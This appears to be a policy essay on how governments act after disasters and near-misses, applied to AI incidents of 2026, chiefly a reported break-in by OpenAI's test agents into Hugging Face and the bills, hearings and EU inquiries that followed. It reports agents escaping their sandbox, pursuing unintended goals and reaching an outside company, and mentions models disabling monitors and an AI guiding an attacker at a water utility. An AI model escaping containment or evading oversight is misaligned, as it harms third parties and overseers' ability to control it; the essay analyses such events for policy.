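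At Reagan National, an FAA rule to investigate every time a helicopter and a plane came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically would have required 13 investigations a day, and staff would soon have stopped taking them seriously. A rule covering only the closer encounters would have required a manageable two or so a month. Keeping helicopters away whenever planes were using the runway would have been better still, because nobody would have had to predict which encounter would be fatal. It would, however, have inconvenienced some helicopter crews who were in no danger.

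The harmless events mean different things in the two cases. Each of the 85 close encounters brought two aircraft dangerously near each other, so finding more of them would make the route look less safe. But if thousands of harmless users had written what the shooter wrote, the signal would look weaker, which would support OpenAI's decision. An inquiry therefore has to count the earlier events and examine why they ended without harm.

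For Tumbler Ridge, investigators could have OpenAI apply several possible thresholds to the accounts it flagged in 2025 and publish how many people would have been reported to the police under each. One threshold might be a threat against a real place, and another a recommendation from two reviewers. Canada could require this test before it writes a reporting threshold into law. The results might also support measures that need less prediction, such as stopping banned users from returning, which affects everyone OpenAI has already decided to ban and does not send officers to anybody's home.

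The same reasoning applies to the security alert of 27 June 2026, after which OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue. A rule to stop the test after every such alert would have caused little disruption if OpenAI had seen three that year, but it would have needed a narrower rule if it had seen 3,000, though that many alerts would have been alarming in themselves.

Anyone with a stake in the result can distort the test by choosing which cases count as "the same". A company can define the category broadly enough to include thousands of harmless cases, while a plaintiff can add details until it includes only the disaster. Publishing counts under several definitions, as the NTSB did with its wider and narrower distances, makes this harder.

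The outcomes of earlier cases may also be uncertain. It is clear whether two aircraft collided, but OpenAI may never learn what happened to most of the people it banned. Some may have hurt someone without making the news, and others may have been stopped by a parent or a teacher. Investigators could ask police to check a random sample of old accounts against their records, with strict limits on the use of the names. Otherwise, the inquiry would count cases as harmless only because nobody had followed them up.

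## What disasters and near-misses have led governments to do

Governments decide whether to adopt the rules that inquiries recommend, and a disaster's death toll is a poor predictor of whether they will. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it led to an overhaul of American nuclear safety. COVID-19 killed millions, yet governments have since done rather little to prevent another pandemic.

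### Problems, solutions and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change with three "streams" that run mostly independently. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, applies his account to AI. In the problem stream, an event or a statistic convinces people that something is wrong. In the solution stream, specialists work out proposals that seem affordable and practical, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream covers the public mood, changes of leadership and pressure from interest groups. When all three favour the same change, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Kingdon called the people who use it to push a proposal "policy entrepreneurs".

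A disaster only draws governments' attention to a problem, and opportunities to make new policy can arise without a disaster. For example, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI's abilities obvious to politicians. Legislators amended the draft EU AI Act and several countries set up AI safety institutes, although no binding international agreement followed.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and known to the public at about the same time as policymakers. That timing gives officials and companies no chance to settle on a response in private. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared how the US Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Big events usually brought more attention, but the result depended on who was ready to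 use it. An organised group of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to limit damage from future earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he concluded that governments do sometimes learn from disasters, but often by taking up ideas already in circulation.

The US Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident.

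### Does more harm bring a bigger response?

| Event | Harm | National response | International response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths, negligible release of radiation | Large reforms of US regulation and training | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe, about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Soviet changes to the reactor design | Two binding conventions within five months |
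| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the scale | New regulator in Japan; Germany sped up the closure of its reactors | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Roughly 15 to 35 million extra deaths | Emergency measures and vaccines, but little lasting prevention | Treaty agreed in 2025, without the United States or direct enforcement powers |

Three Mile Island was a near-miss in terms of harm to the public, but it frightened people as a disaster would. About 140,000 people left the area. Officials contradicted each other, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. President Carter's commission of inquiry led to major changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. People probably overstate the accident's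 role in the decline of American nuclear power, because electricity companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but saw the failures as something for the United States to fix.

After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government did not disclose what had happened until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Nothing had obliged it to warn other countries, so they could see at once which rule was missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of which the Soviet Union was a member, had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries deal with them. The Option Space argues that without the agency, agreement would probably have taken years.

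The two conventions were also fairly easy to accept, because governments promised only to notify each other of accidents and to help if asked. They did not agree on how to run a reactor safely until a separate convention in 1994. The speed of the response after Chernobyl is therefore a poor guide to how quickly governments would accept limits on AI development. The plants' operators modelled a new world association on the inspection body that the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island, a near-miss seven years before Chernobyl that had produced no treaty.

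When the Fukushima accident happened, conventions on notification and assistance already existed, and most of the damage was inside Japan, so other governments had less reason to negotiate a new treaty. But a count of treaties alone would leave out Germany's decision to close its reactors sooner because of the accident, which had done Germany no direct harm.

COVID-19 followed smaller warnings. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to stronger international reporting rules, but calls for better coordination after the Ebola outbreak of 2014 produced no new binding agreement. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the treaty that followed COVID-19, and did not fully settle how to share dangerous pathogens. They have made surprisingly little use of fairly cheap protections, such as mask stockpiles, wastewater monitoring and ultraviolet light to clean indoor air.

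### Conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot:

- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.

Conditions were unusually good for a treaty on the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that some industrial gases could destroy ozone, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN had a framework for negotiations, and the manufacturer DuPont was developing profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. COVID-19 also crossed borders, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from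 and competed for vaccines.

A belief about what caused a disaster may be enough to make a government act, even if the belief is wrong. When TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb. President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security within weeks, and Congress passed new security measures that autumn. Investigators later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded. A government that acts on the first plausible explanation for an AI incident could likewise regulate the wrong thing.

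The five conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The newsletter hand-picked cases that were well documented, often came up in debates about AI, and varied in how much cooperation followed. The variation helps, but the conditions were drawn from the same few cases used to illustrate them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so it is easy to find a combination that fits half a dozen events. A better test would start with every accident above a certain size, have someone rate the conditions without knowing what governments did, and then compare the ratings with how governments responded.

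The list also leaves out agreements that governments reached without a disaster. They negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major accident in Antarctica or in space.

### Would an AI disaster turn people against AI?

In 2026, people who want to halt the development of superintelligence published a stricter set of tests for whether an event would lead governments to restrain AI development itself. The event must be likely, and must happen early enough to matter. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising to the people whose minds it needs to change. They must blame AI for it and respond by opposing further AI development. A suitable policy must also be ready, though this depends less on the event than on the people preparing for it.

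| Test | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on vital infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, because safeguards are imperfect | Plausible, though defenders have AI too |
| Early enough | Doubtful, because the pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Plausible, because attackers already use AI agents |
| Vivid | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
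| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because people may get used to a slow rise in attacks |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's role is greater than people expect |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Turns people against AI development | Unlikely, because AI would also help fight the disease | Unlikely, because companies would offer AI as the defence |

A virus designed with a chatbot's help might look the same as a natural one, and the evidence might be scattered across several accounts at different companies. A cyberattack is easier to trace, but people may not care much about it. A 2015 attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and drew little attention outside the security profession. The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but the company shut the pipeline down and Americans queued for petrol.

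The ratings are judgements, and they support their authors' existing view that nobody should wait for a warning shot. Many useful responses also don't depend on the last test. If a pandemic led governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, the screening would make another pandemic less likely even if nobody slowed AI down.

By these tests, the Hugging Face intrusion was a mixed warning. It was sudden, it surprised most people outside AI safety, and its cause was clear once OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible, but it disrupted hardly anyone's daily life.

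### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The next day, Connor Leahy of Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, said people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on a federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

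Two days is very fast, but the sponsors had a head start. The draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. This fits Kingdon's theory well, because the sponsors already had a solution and the intrusion gave them a problem that made other people listen.

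The bill would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to shut these systems down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a company to slow, suspend or shut down the system. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and an appeal to the department would not pause the order.

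Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes the system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

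Only one of these requires harm, so the bill would cover many more near-misses than California's law does. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this gap and adds that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, whereas OpenAI had not released its prototype.

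A lawyer could argue that the bill still applies. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also already available to the public. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable reply.

A shutdown order would not have helped much in July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but didn't know they were inside another company. A kill switch is more useful when a developer knows what its system is doing and is too slow or unwilling to stop it. A shutdown order would also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. Lieu has acknowledged that the bill, as written, does not cover these models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*).

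In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it in January. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken some existing rules. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or openness about risk. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, published an outline in November that would let states keep stricter laws, but late that month Broadband Breakfast had still seen no revised bill text. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that stops states from going further. An alarming event can therefore lead to a federal law that requires less of companies than some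 states already do.

### The Senate hearing and the lawsuit

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee on homeland security held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's Republican chair, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay even without proof that it was careless.

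The senators agreed more about the danger than about what to do. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so tightly. Their disagreement concerns the newsletter's condition about governments' interests, which may be the hardest for AI to meet. Rules on liability and reporting depend less on this condition, because one country can adopt them alone without stopping development.

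At the same hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described another near-miss, in which an AI system directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, so for them the most useful response to AI incidents may be a bigger security budget.

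The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants a court order that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and does not ask for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". The group was not the victim of the break-in, which may make the case harder to bring. Hugging Face has said that it will not take legal action, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

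In the same article, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. The law treats an AI agent differently because a machine may not be able to form the intent that many laws require. Courts have not yet decided how far the company is responsible for what its agent does.

### The European Union's investigation

On 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The timing was a coincidence, because the date had been in the EU's AI Act since 2024. Detailed rules for running such cases took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings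 Implementing Act*. The unit responsible had only 36 people (The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*).

On 9 October, the European Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the advisers the first formal requests for information had gone to leading AI companies. Among other things, the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought them insufficient.

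Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

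Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the plans who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act's text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. The exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to tests that a developer deliberately runs in the real world, so it may not apply to agents that attack a real company.

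The Commission therefore appears to have a reasonable case about GPT-5.6 Sol and a weaker one about the unreleased prototype. If the companies win on the prototype, the Act will not apply to the most capable models at a stage when developers often switch safeguards off.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Did it exist before the intrusion became public? |
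|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in committee | Yes, as a draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; sponsors still revising it | Partly; it grew out of a draft from June |
| Strict liability for harm by AI agents | Suggested at the Senate hearing | The legal idea is old |
| Court order against OpenAI | Requested; OpenAI contests it | No |
| EU requests for information | Sent; the Commission is assessing the replies | The power came from the 2024 Act |
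| EU formal investigations | Reportedly planned, not opened | The power came from the 2024 Act |
| US review of models' hacking abilities before release | Voluntary; White House discussing the details with companies | Yes, in an executive order of 2 June |

None of these measures is a binding law passed because of the intrusion. The Commission could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic because EU legislators had given it that power two years earlier, while supporters of new American rules were still looking for votes. This fits Birkland's and the newsletter's emphasis on preparation. The intrusion's effect is hard to measure because the EU's powers and the American review would have existed without it.

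It is too early to say that the intrusion failed to change policy. Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions in five months, but the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months and the pandemic treaty more than three years. The incoming Congress may be more receptive. But attention usually fades, and the bills' supporters may need another incident to revive it.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting also led to lawsuits and a proposed law in Canada, but legislators took from it a lesson about when to call the police, not how to contain an AI agent. Two incidents involving the same company can lead to separate responses, so a government's action on one is weak evidence that it will act on the other.

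### Is hype steering regulators to the wrong fixes?

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks politicians drew the wrong lesson from the intrusion. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described its own failure in a way that advertised its product. OpenAI focused on how its models were capable and determined enough to escape, and much less on how it had turned off safeguards and built a poor sandbox. It also gave Hugging Face access to its defensive tools, which turned the victim into a customer. Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the breach. She calls the pattern "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself.

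Klonick argues that a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI presented it, a machine that is too powerful. In her view, the intrusion revealed more ordinary problems. A company exposed an outsider to harm, and there was no external oversight, no duty to disclose the test beforehand and no clear liability. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. She warns that a bad choice could last, as the EU's rules on website cookies have, because replacing a regulatory system is much harder than starting one.

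Her criticism of the bill is largely right. The bill would probably not cover the event that made it famous, and OpenAI's staff made the kind of ordinary mistake she describes when they let the test continue after an alert in June. But she goes too far when she writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and found another way out about a day after OpenAI resumed its tests. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) agrees that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a publicity opportunity, but argues that the implications are real and extend well beyond OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, saw similar behaviour in its own tests.

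Klonick's proposals don't depend on her view of the hype. Someone who fears an AI takeover has at least as much reason to want audits and incident reports as someone who thinks AI companies merely cut corners.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has raised a different objection, arguing that existing law largely suffices. Breaking into a company's computers is already illegal, and the US government showed in June that it could act quickly against a model it considered dangerous. It used export controls, and Anthropic took its two most powerful models offline.

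Lieu, in *AI already too powerful*, replies that the June episode supports his case. The government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, with no set thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown that affected users around the world. Klonick concludes nearly the opposite, that a kill switch already exists in practice and a second one is less urgent. Both could be right about the government's power, but Lieu has the better argument about procedure, because his bill would at least define the events that justify an order and let the company challenge it in court.

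Existing law is weakest on disclosure, since California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share, may not cover the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that an official may need the information a report would provide to decide whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". They propose that companies report unexpected events and internal security failures, including those that involve unreleased models, and that authorities have the power to ask follow-up questions. Companies could report less urgent events periodically and in anonymised form to limit the burden.

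According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*, Delangue used a CBS interview to call for a rule requiring companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents, and he wants them to publish the records of what the agents did. Klonick, Arnold and Llerena also favour mandatory reporting, though they disagree with many supporters of the kill switch about what the intrusion showed. Lieu and Moran could meet much of this demand by limiting their exception for tests to events that stay inside the test environment. A company would then have to report an agent that got out and pursued a goal of its own, even if someone had deliberately switched off its safeguards.

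## Deciding whether to act before or after a disaster

A duty to report incidents costs little, so a government needs little evidence to justify it. Expensive measures need more. Suppose a government is considering whether to make AI developers run their most dangerous tests on computers with no connection to any outside network. The requirement is worth its cost if:

probability of disaster × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

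Rearranging this gives the action threshold, the probability of disaster above which the measure is worth its cost:

action threshold = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the isolated computers would halve the risk for $2 billion a year, the threshold is 2 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 4% a year.

The analyst who counted break-ins by AI agents put the yearly risk at 2.9% after five near-misses, and at 5.7% if one of the five had been a disaster. Whether the difference matters depends on what the measure costs:

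| Yearly cost | Action threshold | Five near-misses (2.9%) | Four near-misses and a disaster (5.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | Act | Act |
| $2 billion | 4% | Don't act | Act |
| $4 billion | 8% | Don't act | Don't act |

The disaster should change the decision only when the threshold lies between the two estimates, which here means the measure costs between $1.45 billion and $2.85 billion a year. If the measure costs $1 billion a year, a government that waits for a disaster saves that amount but accepts $1.45 billion a year in avoidable expected losses. If it costs $4 billion a year, the measure is poor value even after a disaster, and the government should look for a cheaper one.

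The $100 billion already lost is not a reason to adopt the measure, because nothing can recover it. But a disaster can change the estimates used to calculate the threshold. If the disaster turns out to cost $200 billion, the threshold for the $2 billion measure falls to 2%. If the agents escaped from computers that were already isolated, the measure removes less of the risk than people thought, and the threshold rises. Officials who change their minds after a disaster should be able to say which estimate changed.

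People who disagree about AI may be much further apart than 2.9% and 5.7%. An analyst who had expected one break-in in ten to end in disaster would estimate 20% after the five near-misses, or 40% if one of them had been a disaster. An analyst who had expected one in 1,000 would estimate 0.3% or 0.6%. With a threshold of 4%, the first should act in both cases and the second in neither, so even a disaster would not settle their disagreement over the measure.

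### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that money can make up for any loss. A company can rebuild its servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action has uncertain effects and might do permanent damage, keeping the option to decide later has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

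Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring $3 billion in benefits, but there is a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous capability that would cause $100 billion of damage. Publishing now is worth $1 billion on average, which is better than never publishing. Now suppose that six months of testing would reveal the capability if it exists, and that the delay would reduce the benefits to $2.5 billion. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, so waiting would be worth 98% of $2.5 billion, or $2.45 billion, on average. Even if the tests missed half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth about $1.5 billion.

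Waiting is valuable here because nobody can undo publication. The same argument can count against regulation, since laws are also hard to reverse. A temporary restriction is easier to undo than either. Waiting has value only if useful information will arrive in time, and getting that information from a disaster means suffering great harm first.

The rule also uses today's risk, which may grow as AI becomes more capable. If the risk doubled every year from 2.9%, it would pass the 4% threshold within six months. A measure that took two years to set up would take effect when the risk was almost 12%. To have it ready at 4%, the government would have to begin when the risk was 1%, the analyst's estimate before any of the near-misses. The doubling is only an illustration, and better safeguards could slow the growth. But officials should compare the threshold with the risk they expect while the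 measure is in force.

False alarms can make companies and the public take the government's next warning less seriously. Suppose each quiet year under the measure does $1 billion worth of damage to the government's credibility. The threshold for the $2 billion measure then rises from 4% to about 5.9%, so the measure would no longer be justified even after the disaster. The damage is probably much smaller for isolated computers, which few people would notice, than for a public order to shut down a popular AI service. False alarms also do not always destroy trust. The needless evacuation before Hurricane Bertha had little effect on how people in South Carolina responded to the next storm. Officials can limit the damage by giving a probability with each warning, since a quiet year does not show that an estimate of 4% was wrong.

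### Wait, but prepare

The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating AI now and prepare to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. They think that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody knows which dangers it will bring. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so they want governments to start now. Their proposals include reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and government testing of models.

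The best argument for waiting until after a disaster to act is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules written for the wrong danger can do harm, and they tend to stay in place.

They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. If so, restrictions would barely reduce the risk or might even increase it, and they would not be justified however likely a disaster was. This is a serious objection to stopping AI development in one country, but a much weaker one to containment rules, because a developer that keeps its own agents out of other people's computers removes that risk whatever other countries do.

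Winter and Bullock are less convincing on costs. They think the stakes are high enough for governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, even if any one measure has a 95% chance of wasting the money. The same reasoning makes it hard to reject a restriction because it would cost the industry a few billion dollars. They concede that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting", but they don't specify what evidence would show this. Without such a test, a government could keep preparing until a disaster forced it to act.

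### Act on near-misses

Near-misses provide evidence while the damage is still small. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

The main objection is that people can draw almost any lesson from a near-miss. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes two people who drew different lessons from this one. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, expected pressure for more rigorous testing and better containment before release. She compared these safeguards to a car's seat belts and brakes, which should be in place before anyone drives it. Nate Soares took the break-in as a warning "to not make them smarter",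 which he thought would probably require global collaboration.

The decision rule helps separate these two proposals. The break-in was direct evidence that containment had failed, and better containment is fairly cheap, so one near-miss could justify it. Stopping the whole world from building more capable models would cost vastly more, and the break-in did not test most of the steps between a hacked company and human extinction. Soares's proposal may still be right, but it therefore depends mainly on his theory of where AI is heading, and the near-miss adds only modest support.

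A government that acts only after near-misses will have none to respond to if the most dangerous AI systems give no warning, as Soares and Yudkowsky fear.

### Act on theory alone

People who would act before any incident argue that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. They also count historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attacks on a system as evidence, though they don't argue that theory alone justifies every measure. They quote an international scientific report on AI that describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may be too late to prevent harm.

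The nuclear comparison is a little too favourable. Before the first bomb test in 1945, physicists had measured fission and run a controlled chain reaction, so they had already tested much of the theory piece by piece. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a very capable AI system will have. Without one, a government could imagine many catastrophes but would struggle to decide which ones justify spending billions of dollars.

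Theories of AI risk have had some predictive success. Researchers had worried for years that an AI system might slip out of human control while pursuing its task, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did something much like this. The incident gives sceptics a reason to take the next prediction more seriously, though it doesn't confirm predictions about extinction. Advocates of these theories could strengthen their case by publishing predictions that researchers can test safely, such as how often a new model will try to disable its monitor.

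### When missing evidence is a reason to act

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. In 1965 a cancer doctor made an argument similar to Newsom's about tobacco, telling the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

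The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that everyone who makes the demand is stalling.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 measures of this kind. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

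The decision rule supports this distinction. If a reporting duty cost the industry $10 million a year and removed 1% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, its action threshold would be a 1% annual chance of that disaster. This calculation leaves out the value of the reported information for later decisions. The cost could also be lower, since Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

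Some developers may object that reporting is the first step towards stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That seems right, although a badly designed reporting requirement can still discourage companies from keeping honest records.

Supporters of all three positions can therefore accept reporting rules and independent testing. Their real disagreement is about restrictions that cost billions of dollars.

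### Triggers fixed in advance

Two identical break-ins can end differently because an alert engineer was on duty for only one of them. If legislators choose their response afterwards, the law may depend on that chance difference. They can avoid this by deciding in advance which events will trigger which response, and by defining those events by what the AI system did. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

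An analyst can use the action threshold to write such a trigger. With the same starting beliefs as before, these are the numbers of break-ins in one year that would justify each version of the measure:

| Yearly cost of the measure | Break-ins needed if all end harmlessly | Break-ins needed if one is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 | 2 |
| $2 billion | 8 | 4 |
| $4 billion | 18 | 8 |

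A disaster roughly halves the number of break-ins needed before the government acts, so the outcome still counts as evidence, but the government doesn't have to wait for a disaster. A strict count gives companies a reason to hide the eighth break-in or to insist that it was part of the seventh. The rule therefore has to define what counts as a single break-in, and someone outside the company should check the logs.

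Triggers can also go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because passing a new law can take many months. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds a similar weakness in Europe, where the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be.

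Many AI companies have published their own thresholds and the safety measures they would take if a threshold were crossed. Bommasani and colleagues caution that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep these promises. A company can loosen a threshold just as it becomes inconvenient, so governments should put the most important thresholds into law.

### When to involve other countries

Countries have no agreed rule for when one should involve others in an AI incident. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a flowchart with three possible results: "escalate" to an international response, send an "alert" that offers information or support, or take no international action.

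The first questions are whether AI was a cause and whether the system is in scope. The incident then escalates at once, even without confirmed harm, if any of these has happened:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has copied out the weights of a model that could be seriously misused, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
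- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

For other incidents, an assessor checks for related events with the same root cause. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. The assessor adds up the harm from related events and escalates the incident if the total reaches either of the top two levels on a five-level scale. The assessor can also escalate smaller incidents if they are spreading across borders or have done permanent damage that affects other countries.

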